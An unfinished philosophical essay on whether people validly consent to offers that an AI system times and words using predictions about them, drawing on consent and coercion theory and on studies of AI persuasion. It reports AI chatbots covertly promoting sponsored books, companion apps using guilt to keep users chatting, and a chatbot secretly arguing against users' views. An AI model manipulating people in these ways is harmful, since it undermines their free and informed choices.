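# When an AI System Predicts People and Makes Them Offers, Is Their Acceptance Consent?

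## What does consent do, and what makes it valid?

Consent is the act of permitting someone to do what would otherwise wrong you. People consent when they sign a contract, agree to an operation or lend out a car, and large parts of medicine, commerce and law depend on consent. The party who asks for it usually has only a rough idea of what the answer will be. An AI system that models a particular person can predict the answer much better, and its operator can use the model to choose the terms, wording and timing of an offer so that the person is likely to accept. Does that acceptance still count as consent? Philosophers have argued about consent for decades, mostly with patients, research subjects and sexual partners in mind, and many of their distinctions apply to this case.

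On the usual account, consent is a power to waive rights. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines a traveller, late for a flight, who asks to borrow a friend's car. The traveller owes the friend a duty not to take the car, and the friend's agreement removes that duty. In the same way, consent turns theft into a gift and battery into surgery. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this power "moral magic" in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, first published in 1996, and the name stuck. Hurd's later book review, *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?* (2005), includes the example of commercial use of a person's name and likeness, which consent can make into biography. Similarly, a company that clones an actor's voice without asking wrongs the actor, and the actor's consent can remove that wrong.

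Consent removes only that wrong, however. Renzo points out that borrowing the car may still be the wrong thing to do if the trip is trivial and the friend's family needs the car. Kiener (2022) distinguishes a narrow sense of "permissible", in which an act does not wrong the person who agreed to it, from a wide sense, in which the act is right all things considered. Valid consent makes an act permissible in the narrow sense. There may also be duties that no consent can cancel. O'Neil (2018), in *Consent in Clinical Research*, mentions the view that study volunteers cannot release researchers from a duty to share the study's benefits on fair terms, and someone could say the same about the price of a voice.

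A person can also say yes without exercising the power. In *Why does duress undermine consent?*, Dougherty (2019) describes a customer who agrees to an avant-garde haircut because the hairdresser is threatening them with the scissors. The haircut would still wrong the customer, even though they agreed to it. Treating such agreement as consent can be a grave mistake. Hurd recounts a 1992 Texas case in which a stranger broke into a woman's home and came at her with a knife. She agreed to submit if he wore a condom. A grand jury declined to indict him for rape, and according to one participant, several jurors had taken her bargain for consent.

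Hurd would say that the woman did not consent at all. Bioethicists more often say that a person in her position consents, but that the consent is invalid. Their vocabulary is more convenient, partly because ordinary speakers use the word "consent" so loosely. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers gave laypeople more than two dozen scenarios and found that most of them think a person can consent even when the other party has defrauded them. Valid consent is agreement that makes permissible what would otherwise wrong the person who agrees.

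### The conditions and where they came from

Doctors did not always ask for patients' consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts that physicians in the Hippocratic tradition of ancient Greece learned to conceal most things from patients, including their prospects. The modern consent requirement owes much to research scandals. After Nazi doctors forced prisoners into harmful experiments, the judges at Nuremberg wrote a code for research on human beings that made voluntary consent "absolutely essential". In the United States, investigators in the Tuskegee syphilis study passed off a painful lumbar puncture as free treatment, though it had no therapeutic purpose. Doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injections contained.

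The New York doctors argued in their defence that the injection carried no serious risk, so the patients did not need the information to protect themselves. O'Neil replies that the doctors had infringed the patients' right to decide what happens to their bodies, and that this was wrong whether or not harm followed. From the 1970s, bioethicists such as Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress based the consent requirement on autonomy, or governing one's own life, more than on protection from harm. That work produced the now standard requirements for valid consent, which are competence, adequate information and voluntariness.

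Competence is the capacity to reach a decision that reflects one's own values. It requires some ability to judge the facts and to act on that judgement, and it depends on the decision being made. O'Neil observes that an adult may be competent to choose a treatment but not to enrol in a trial if they cannot grasp how research differs from care. Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn’t Work*, gives the example of a small girl who can buy a chocolate mouse but cannot consent to surgery without her parents.

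The information condition concerns what a person knows about what they are agreeing to. Bromwich and Millum (2018) note in *Lies, Control, and Consent* that a surgeon who gets a patient's signature by lying about the risks does not have valid consent, and hardly anyone disagrees. But people have long disputed how much the party seeking consent must disclose, beyond not lying, and how much the person giving it must understand.

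Voluntariness requires that consent not result from someone else's illegitimate control. Coercion by threat makes consent involuntary on every account. It is much less clear whether generous offers, desperate circumstances or manipulation can do so.

How strictly these conditions apply depends on what is at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the case for rigorous consent procedures is stronger the riskier and more private the act is, and the greater the conflicts of interest of whoever performs it. Wertheimer, in *Consent to Sexual Relations* (2003), adds that there is no reason to expect surgery and buying a television to have the same information requirement. A licence to clone someone's voice presumably falls somewhere between the two. It is a commercial deal, but it concerns something personal, and a clone may be hard to withdraw once it is in use.

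### An offer chosen by prediction

A predictive system is an AI system that models how a particular person will respond and uses the model to choose what to offer, how and when. In its simplest form, it starts with a list of possible offers that differ in price, wording and deadline. For each offer, it estimates the chance that this person will accept and multiplies that by what the operator would gain if they did. It then sends the offer with the highest result. A good salesman does something similar by intuition, but the system calculates it for each person and can compare as many offers as its operator wants.

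In an invented case, an AI agent acting for a company offers Mara, a voice actor, $900 for the right to clone her voice. She must answer by midnight. Her rent is due tomorrow, and missing it would cost her the equivalent of $600. A rival buyer would pay $2,000, and there is a 70% chance that the rival's offer arrives within four days. The company values the licence at $2,800. Its system estimates that Mara's reservation price tonight, the lowest she would accept, is $800, and that she has an 80% chance of accepting by midnight. If the offer stayed open for a week, the system estimates that chance would be 30%.

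If Mara accepts $900, the company comes out $1,900 ahead. The midnight offer is worth $1,520 to it on average (80% of $1,900) and the week-long offer only $570, so the system sends the midnight offer. Raising the price would not easily make the week-long offer more profitable than the midnight one. Even if Mara were certain to accept within the week, any price above $1,280 would earn the company less than the midnight offer does on average.

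If Mara lets the offer lapse and misses her rent, she has a 70% chance of $2,000, which is worth $1,400 on average. Subtracting the $600 leaves $800, so the company's offer is worth $100 more to her than holding out.

Even if nobody at the company intended to exploit the date her rent was due, a search for the highest score would choose midnight. Lack of intent does not by itself clear the company. Dougherty describes someone who lets a notorious bully pinch them because they have good reason to fear for their glasses, and he holds that this consent is invalid whatever the bully intends. On his view, validity depends on how the situation affects the person deciding and whether they have a legitimate complaint about it.

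### Validity, good decisions and fair asking

Suppose Mara accepts at eleven that night. We can ask whether her consent is valid, whether accepting is a good decision for her, and whether the company acted wrongly in seeking her consent. People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

Whether the decision was good is the easiest question to separate from the others. *The Social Value Misconception and the Ethics of Enrollment* (Bromwich, 2025) distinguishes two aims of the consent process in research, which are to obtain valid consent and to help the person decide well. Researchers wrong participants if they go ahead on invalid consent, but not if the consent is valid and the decision is merely poor, although they have a limited duty to help people choose better. Competent adults are entitled to make their own mistakes, and a Jehovah's Witness may refuse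 a blood transfusion that every doctor recommends.

Regret is therefore weak evidence that consent was invalid. Bromwich and Millum imagine a woman, Riya, who disapproves of adultery but sleeps with a man who has truthfully told her he is married, and feels terrible afterwards. They say that her decision was unwise but her consent was valid, and that it would not have been valid if he had lied about being married. If the rival's $2,000 arrives on the third day, Mara will wish she had waited, but her regret will not invalidate her agreement. Nor does a good outcome make consent valid. A patient may come out of an operation in perfect health and still have a grievance against the surgeon who lied to get the signature.

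Hyams gives a deeper reason for keeping validity and good judgement apart. When people judge whether consent is valid, Hyams argues, they consider partly whether anyone has violated the person's rights or threatened to. If the conditions of valid consent existed to protect people from bad choices, they ought to apply wherever bad choices are likely. That purpose would explain the competence condition, since a small child or a very drunk adult is likely to choose badly, but it would not explain the others. A person with poor alternatives is no worse at picking the best of them than a person with good ones, and a false belief is just as likely to lead someone astray when the mistake is their own as when another party planted it. Yet most people think that a planted belief can void consent and that a person's own mistake usually does not.

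Validity is harder to isolate when we consider the conduct of the party who asks for consent. Dougherty distinguishes whether the consent creates a new permission from whether it was permissible to induce it as the asker did. But he uses an answer to the second question to help settle the first. A bully who threatens someone into agreeing wrongs them by making the threat, and because of that wrong, the bully cannot appeal to the agreement.

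Consent can be valid even when there is a fault in how it was sought. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, adapts a real case of a woman, Betty, who refuses surgery for early cervical cancer, partly because she does not trust a Black doctor. In Kiener's version, the medical team sends in a white nurse from Betty's own religious community, whose word she takes as close to infallible, to tell her to take the evidence seriously. The influence is hidden from Betty, she could hardly resist it, and it exploits a prejudice, so it fails all the usual tests for a permissible nudge. But in one variant, it only gets her to look at the evidence. She then weighs the facts herself and chooses the operation, and Kiener judges her consent valid.

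Some theorists leave less room for such cases. O'Neil leans towards the view that any breach of a researcher's duty to disclose invalidates consent if it leaves the subject ignorant of something material. He also describes a view on which the breach wrongs the subject, but the consent stands as long as the subject understood which rights they were giving up. He finds this too lenient. A patient might agree to painful biopsies in a trial only because the researcher has hidden from her that the treatment is available elsewhere, and it is hard to believe that her consent is valid.

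That may well be right about disclosure, but not about every wrong committed along the way. If the company had pestered Mara with thirty messages in an afternoon, and she had then taken the deal because she wanted the money, the company would owe her an apology for the pestering, but it would be odd to say it had stolen her voice.

There are three possible verdicts on her acceptance. If it is valid and the company sought it fairly, the company may clone her voice and she has no complaint about how it got her permission. If it is valid but wrongfully obtained, the company may still clone her voice, but it has wronged her by how it got her permission and may owe her an apology, compensation or better terms. If it is invalid, cloning her voice wrongs her even though she said yes. Some philosophers favor finer distinctions. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, propose partial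 validity for consent that a person gives to one party because another is coercing them, and Dougherty has argued that consent can make an act less gravely wrong without making it permissible. The three verdicts are coarser, but they settle whether the company may use the voice.

Treating Mara's acceptance as invalid also has a drawback for her. Wertheimer describes a tension between two ways of respecting a person's autonomy: protecting them from what they have not properly agreed to, and leaving them able to make things permissible when they want to. Stricter requirements for valid consent do more of the first but less of the second. A rule that voided every acceptance given under a midnight deadline would protect Mara from a company that chose the deadline to suit itself. But her rent is due in the morning, and the rule would also prevent her from making a binding deal with any buyer who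 really did need an answer that night.

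## How well can AI systems predict and change what people choose?

Mara's case rests on two assumptions: the company's system can estimate how she will respond to different offers, and it can change her answer through its wording and timing. Researchers have tested both in the last two years, though seldom together, and the evidence for the second is much stronger.

### Predicting a particular person

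In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained a large language model on psychology experiments written out as text. In these experiments, people chose between gambles, for example, or learned which of several slot machines paid best. Given the instructions and what a participant has done so far, the model predicts the next choice. When tested on participants whose data it had not seen, it generally predicted their behaviour better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for single tasks.

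*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of thought and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. This objection is serious if the aim is to explain the mind, but it matters less to a company that only wants to know whether Mara will say yes. A bigger obstacle for the company is that Centaur's predictions about a participant rely mainly on that person's earlier choices in the same task, and the company has no long record of Mara's choices about selling her voice.

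The other approach starts from what people say about themselves. Researchers give a language model someone's interview transcript or survey answers and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. The result is often called a digital twin. In 2024, Park and colleagues built about 1,000 of them and scored them with a measure that later studies have kept using. People do not always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked participants the same questions again two weeks later and divided each twin's accuracy by the participant's own consistency. A score of 1 means that the twin matches the participant's original answers as well as the participant did two weeks later. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), the twins scored up to 0.86 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They scored only 0.66 on economic games, in which people decide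 how to share or risk money, and Mara's decision is more like these games.

The best-known successor is Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions, including personality tests and a study of what they would pay for products. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the dataset's basic twins were right 71.7% of the time, which is 87.7% of the rate at which participants repeated their own earlier answers (about 82%). The twins also reproduced about half of the behavioural effects the researchers looked for.

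A model can achieve most of these scores by predicting how people in general answer. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins given a person's full history with twins given only demographic facts, such as age and sex. Accuracy was 0.748 with the full history and 0.746 with demographics alone, while random guessing reached 0.629. The hundreds of extra answers in the full history added almost nothing to accuracy. They did help the twins rank people relative to one another, but the correlation between predicted and actual answers was still modest, and the twins differed from each other less than real people do.

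Personality research shows the same pattern. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's traits from text they had written, and found that a low average error doesn't prove that a model can predict individuals. Most people score near the average on most traits, so a model that guesses close to the average for everyone will rarely be far off, and its worst mistakes will be about unusual people. GPT-4, an older model, did somewhat better than such guessing on some traits. Newer models may do better still, but a low average error alone would not show that they do.

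A company would also have different data. *Synthetic Personalities* points out that published twins are built from surveys designed for the purpose, while firms hold patchier records from loyalty schemes and customer databases. Those records could be worse than a survey for predicting Mara's opinions but better for predicting her purchases.

### Talking people round

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, spent a median of 14 minutes in a text conversation with a partner arguing for it, and rated it again. The partner was either a leading AI model or a human, and participants weren't told which.

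The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They picked the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something neutral. The AI models raised agreement by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

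Participants lose nothing by changing a rating, so the fourth experiment used money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, increased it by 21.3 pence.

The models seem to have beaten the debaters by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead disappeared, although by then the debaters had also been coached. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Some of this persuasion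 may therefore have worked by giving people false beliefs, which is a well-known way for consent to become invalid.

Most of the effect faded. A shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving after about four and a half months. This fading is a weakness if the aim is to win an election, but it would not protect Mara, because the company needs her to be persuaded for only one evening.

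AI systems can change voters' preferences between candidates, although voters are harder to persuade than people with a mild view on a policy. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a model that argued for one of the leading candidates in the American, Canadian or Polish elections. The American part had over 2,000 participants. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. That is a larger shift than political video adverts usually produce. However, Nature Asia (2025) notes that the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and that the effect in a real campaign is uncertain.

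Chatbots may change people's views less in everyday use than in studies. In a field experiment from November 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users to stay in a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that the persuasive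 effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world.

This gives only limited reassurance about commercial offers. The covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise the subject, which they may not have done often, whereas a company making an offer raises the subject itself. When the company writes to Mara about licensing her voice, she has a reason to read the message and reply, so her situation is closer to the open conversation than to the eight covert weeks.

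Knowing the audience has so far added little to AI systems' general persuasive skill. Argyle and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of AI persuasion and found no evidence that tailoring a message to its reader works much better than sending everyone the same one. An earlier study by Hackenburg's group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), also found that personalisation increased persuasion less than how developers trained and prompted a model. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that this study had nearly 77,000 participants and tested 19 models. Argyle and colleagues saw little benefit from conversation, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion* found it 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message.

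These experiments tested tailored arguments, but Mara's company also adjusts the terms of its offers to her. A message that suits her personality may work no better than a generic one. But an offer that expires the night before her rent is due puts her in a different position from the same offer a week after payday, whatever the wording.

### Selling, bargaining and saying goodbye

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) provides the clearest laboratory evidence on shopping. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the e-books in a real catalogue as sponsored, then let 2,012 people choose a book. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of participants chose one, about what chance would produce. When a chatbot listed them first without being told to persuade, only slightly more did (26.8%). The share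 was 61.2% when the chatbot was told to persuade. Telling it to hide its intent lowered the share to 40.7%, but participants then had great difficulty identifying the books it had promoted.

Participants did not seem to think they had chosen badly. They could swap their book for $1, and those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. A "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand made no significant difference to what people chose, although *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing persuasive intent weakens political persuasion.

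A book worth about a dollar is a small stake. ProMarket describes another experiment in which shoppers who took advice from conversational AI spent more without getting better products. Sales gains on real sites look more modest, and some of them probably come from the AI being helpful. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven field experiments that a large online retailer ran in 2023 and 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3%, but the comparison group had no live help. AI-written advertising had no detectable effect. Customers did not return more goods or leave worse ratings, which suggests the chatbot did not push many of them into purchases they regretted.

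In the most recent field trial, *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a sales agent his company sells, on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. Developers trained Javo partly by comparing replies from real sales conversations and favouring those that came before a purchase, a booking or other progress over those that came before the customer stalled or left. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo sold about as often as human staff, at 1.8% of the cost per conversation. These results count against the broadest version of Tadepalli's claim, though matching human staff falls far short of overpowering customers.

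Both trials measured how better conversation affects sales when the terms stay the same, so neither tested the kind of offer that Mara receives. Fang and colleagues kept prices the same across their groups, and Javo could not offer discounts or terms outside the site's own policy.

Language models have been surprisingly poor at bargaining, although that would seem to be where a model of the other side is most useful. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents haggle over a car, with ten terms to negotiate, including price, delivery and warranty. In some rounds, an agent received a ranked list of what the other side cared about. The agents understood the list and mentioned it in their reasoning, but did not reliably profit from it. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse, because the seller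 used the list to accommodate the buyer. The final price depended heavily on the first price either side named.

Other tests had similar results. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), several small models acting as sellers often revealed their reservation price early, against instructions. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers, while agents built on Bayesian statistics pushed hard for the largest gain and often rejected offers. Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in these experiments. The experiments also do not cover an obvious design, in which a statistical program picks the offer and a language model only writes the message. The system in Mara's case uses this design, so a language model's tendency to accommodate the other side would not help her much.

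Companion apps show what timing can do even without a model of the individual. These apps, such as Replika and Character.ai, offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and many earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user in 200 short chats on each of six apps, ending each chat by saying goodbye. On five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to delay the exit, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used one.

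The researchers then tried the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and sent it a farewell. When the chatbot replied with a plain goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent about fifteen times as many messages. Curiosity explained much of that effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages that other tactics drew. Enjoyment explained none of it. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of the users said again that they wanted to leave. Everyone in a group received the same line, so the chatbot only needed to detect that a user was leaving.

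Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge argue in *Beware the Intention Economy* (2024) that firms will combine these abilities to trade in people's intentions as they now trade in attention. AI assistants would infer what a user is planning and predict what the user will do, and firms would sell the chance to influence it. In one of the paper's scenarios, described by Tech Monitor, companies bid in real time to steer someone who is about to book a restaurant, a flight or a hotel.

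Chaudhary and Penn base this on a close reading of technical papers, which they say show that developers are already exploring such tools. They do not measure a working market, and the University of Cambridge's own account mostly describes what language models "could" do. Parts of the forecast are plausible, since ordinary requests reveal a good deal about people. AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for quick weeknight recipes and may well be a working parent. The forecast is weakest on predicting what individuals will do, for which the twin studies give little support.

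### How much of Mara's case is realistic?

The company would have to find out when Mara's rent is due, more than predict it. She might mention the date to a chatbot or ask whether the payment could arrive by tomorrow. Anyone who knew the date could guess that she would be keener to sell the night before.

The estimates of 80% and 30% are realistic if they are averages. A company that licenses many voices can give some actors until midnight and others a week, then count the acceptances. It would learn which deadline works better on people like Mara without modelling her in particular. Even if the estimates are quite wrong, the midnight offer is more profitable as long as more people accept it, because the price is the same either way. If only half of the actors in her position accepted the midnight offer, it would still be worth $950 on average, against $570 for the week-long offer.

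A current model could write Mara a persuasive message and answer her objections all evening, but it is harder to say how much this would change her decision. The participants in the experiments were giving away part of a pound or picking a cheap book. Mara is deciding about her own voice, so she has more reason to be careful, but she has only until midnight to check what the system tells her.

The $800 reservation price is the least realistic number. Nothing in the twin studies suggests that a system could estimate one person's lowest price so closely, and the twins did worst on decisions about money. If Mara's true figure were $950, she would refuse, and the company would lose that deal and make others. If the system could be certain of $800, the company could offer her $801 and keep the other $99. The company can already choose the deadline without predicting individuals any better.

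## Can an offer coerce?

The company in Mara's case offers her money without threatening her, and if she declines, it leaves her alone. But it has picked the night when she most needs the money, and many people would say that such an offer forces her to accept. If it forces her in the way a robber would, her consent is invalid. Philosophers disagree about whether an offer can force someone in that way, and much of the disagreement is about what the party making the offer did beforehand.

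### Threats, offers and baselines

Most of the modern debate goes back to Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises his view. One person coerces another if he tells her that an action of hers will have a consequence she dislikes, and she believes him and avoids the action at least partly for that reason. This description does not yet distinguish a robber from a bookseller who will hand over a book only for $20, because the bookseller also attaches an unwelcome consequence to not paying.

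Nozick distinguished threats from offers using a baseline, the situation we compare a proposal with to judge whether it makes someone better or worse off. We compare the baseline with whichever outcome of the proposal the person likes less. If the robber's victim keeps her wallet, he shoots her, which is much worse than how her evening would otherwise have gone, so he has made a threat. If the bookseller's customer keeps her $20, she goes home without the book, just as she would have if he had never spoken, so he has made an offer. Mara's company also makes an offer by this test, because if she refuses, she is short of her rent, as she would have been if the company had never written.

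Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and he saw that this phrase is ambiguous. He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. The owner then says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave performs a certain task. This proposal is an offer relative to the statistical baseline, which is what normally happens, because the slave would otherwise be beaten. But it is a threat relative to the moral baseline, which is what ought to happen, because the owner ought not to beat him at all.

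Nozick used whichever baseline the victim prefers. The slave prefers a life without beatings, so the moral baseline applies and the owner is threatening him. In another case, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 says he now wants an unpleasant favour as well. Morally, the dealer ought to sell no drugs, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so the statistical baseline applies and the proposal is a threat.

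Both verdicts are plausible, but the rule behind them looks arbitrary. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the baselines disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if preferences always mattered, a power company would be coercing customers when it cut them off for not paying, because they would prefer free electricity. Later theorists have tried to use a single baseline. Wertheimer chose the moral one and David Zimmerman the statistical one.

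### Violating rights or closing off alternatives

Wertheimer gives a two-part test in his 1987 book *Coercion*. The proposal must threaten to leave the person worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and she must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, shows the appeal of the first part with two pharmacists who each demand $50 for a medicine that a customer urgently needs. One runs a private shop and charges a fair price. The other works for a public service that must dispense the medicine for free. The customer has the same choice in both places, but only the public pharmacist coerces her, because only he is withholding something she has a right to.

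Wertheimer holds that need by itself never makes an offer coercive. Kiener and Patterson (2026) quote his reason in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*: the power to consent is most valuable to people whose other options are bad. Someone with cancer, for example, wants to be able to authorise chemotherapy.

Critics reply that many rightful threats are coercive. A police officer who tells a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot violates nobody's rights, yet he seems to coerce the gunman as surely as the gunman coerces his victims. Wertheimer can answer that he designed his test to identify when coercion voids consent, and nobody thinks the officer's threat makes the gunman's surrender invalid.

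Blackmail is harder for Wertheimer, because there the validity of an agreement is at stake. In *Shasta Water Co. v. Croke*, a 1954 case that Kiener and Patterson discuss, a creditor threatened to bring criminal charges over an unrelated matter unless the debtor agreed to pay. People are generally free to report crimes, but the court held that the threat made the agreement void even if the debt was real. Wertheimer answers that we must judge the proposal as well as the threatened act, since it can be wrong to use a legitimate act as leverage. That is surely right, but we still need to know which kinds of leverage are wrong.

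Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, thinks that moral baselines get the order of explanation wrong. Coercion seems wrong because it takes away freedom, but a moral baseline requires us to settle who is in the right before we can say whether anyone was coerced. The charge of coercion then adds nothing to the argument. Zimmerman therefore keeps the statistical baseline and grants that the slave owner is making an offer, but argues that an offer can coerce. It does so when the person would strongly prefer to be in some other feasible situation and the proposer is actively preventing it.

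He illustrates this with two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach and returns the next day to offer him a miserable job as an alternative to starving. The other owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, finds the man first and offers him an equally bad job. Zimmerman says that both exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him.

The best counterexample to Zimmerman's theory appears in one of his own footnotes. A man who needs a car to earn his living steals one from somebody who owns several. Years later, the owner finds the car, takes it back and offers to let the thief have it in return for a moderately unpleasant task. The owner has removed the thief from the situation the thief prefers, so the offer should be coercive under the theory, but the owner seems entitled to set whatever terms he likes for his own car. Zimmerman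 says he is unsure about the case and that we may have to give up a few intuitions if his theory best explains why coercion is wrong. This reply is weak because the theory gets much of its support from intuitions about cases like the island.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection, that the kidnapping coerces the man and the job offer merely takes advantage of this. That may be a better description, but it makes little difference to consent, because the kidnapper can hardly hold the man to the bargain whichever act we call coercive.

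### Pressure and power

In 1986, Joel Feinberg described a well-known example of an offer that may be coercive. A woman's child will die without expensive surgery, and a millionaire will pay for it if she becomes his mistress for a time. He did not make the child ill, and we can assume he has no duty to pay. Wertheimer and Zimmerman would therefore say that he does not coerce her. Feinberg says the millionaire does coerce her, because he deliberately leaves her only one way to avoid something she cannot bear. For her, refusing him is as hard as refusing a gunman who threatens to shoot the child.

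A surgeon who offers a dying patient the only operation that could save her also leaves her one way out, yet nobody thinks her consent is invalid. Feinberg can accept this because he does not think every coercive offer voids consent. *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer*, a chapter on offering prisoners early release in return for medical treatment, explains that Feinberg regards even the mistress's consent as valid. In his view, consent often survives if the proposer found the person already vulnerable, but almost never if he created the vulnerability to exploit it. Feinberg's position on validity is therefore close to Zimmerman's.

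Feinberg also measures the force of a proposal in two ways. Coercive pressure is the loss from refusing minus the loss from complying, and coercive burden is the sum of the two losses. If Mara had no trouble with her rent, waiting for the rival buyer would be worth $1,400 to her on average. Accepting $900 leaves her $500 below that figure, and refusing leaves her $600 below it. The burden is therefore $1,100, but the pressure is only $100, so she could refuse without being foolish. In a similar example from Zimmerman, someone threatens to throw ink on a $200 blazer unless the victim pays $199. Zimmerman is unsure whether that is enough pressure to count as coercion.

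In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (2008), Scott Anderson focuses on the person making the demand. He observes that a gunman and a bookseller can put their demands in the same form. The gunman differs because he has the power to do violence, which his victim must avoid if she is to do anything else she wants. A police officer has that power too, so Anderson can say that officers also coerce people, sometimes justifiably.

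A robber with a convincing toy gun coerces people without having the power to shoot them, which seems to refute this account. Anderson replies that the bluffer relies on the power of real gunmen, and that bluffs would stop working if too many people tried them. This deals with the toy gun but does not help much with offers. Anderson thinks economic power can also be used to coerce, but he does not say how much of it is needed, and every employer and lender has some.

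According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan McGregor holds that superior bargaining power becomes coercive when the weaker party depends on the stronger one, the stronger party can influence whether the weaker party suffers some serious evil, and it takes advantage of this. Mara has nobody else to turn to tonight, though she may have another buyer within four days.

### Coercion as a wrong and as a misfortune

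Some of these disagreements may arise because people use the word "coercion" for different purposes. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, gives the example of a threat to break somebody's window. The threat is a wrongful interference, but it would not excuse the victim for killing someone to save the window. It also does not necessarily void her consent to a contract, since she could refuse and claim compensation for the window. Mitchell Berman concludes that coercion has different conditions in different contexts. Kimberly Ferzan thinks the conditions stay the same but are stricter in some contexts than in others.

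Garnett distinguishes coercion as a wrong that one person does to another from coercion as a bad thing in someone's life. In one of his examples, a man in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000 to a buyer who is not responsible for his poverty. The buyer violates none of the man's rights, so on Wertheimer's test there is no coercion. But the man has to serve a stranger's purposes in order to eat, which Garnett regards as a loss of freedom and calls subjection to a foreign will.

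A person is subject to someone's will in this way if she acts because she believes she has no other way to avoid something intolerable. The other party must also have got her to act by helping to make that belief true, or by planting it if it was false, and must have done so for reasons she does not share. Raising the price of the kidney to a million dollars would make the deal fairer, but the seller would be just as subject to the buyer's will. A person can also be wronged without being subject to another's will. A customs official who threatens to seize a rich traveller's necktie unless he pays a $100 bribe wrongs him, but the traveller can defy the official because he could easily buy another tie for $110.

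Millum and Garnett, in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, use this distinction to settle a dispute in medical ethics. Many members of research ethics committees believe that paying volunteers can be coercive, while most philosophers say it cannot. *Payment in challenge studies*, for example, applies Wertheimer's test and points out that a volunteer who is offered money can still decline. Millum and Garnett argue that offers of payment do not normally undermine consent but do sometimes subject people to another's will.

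One could object that people who complain of coercion usually mean that somebody has wronged them, not just that their lives are going badly. Even if they use the word that way, the distinction is useful because it lets us say that someone had too little freedom when she made a deal, while still recognizing her power to make it.

### Economic duress

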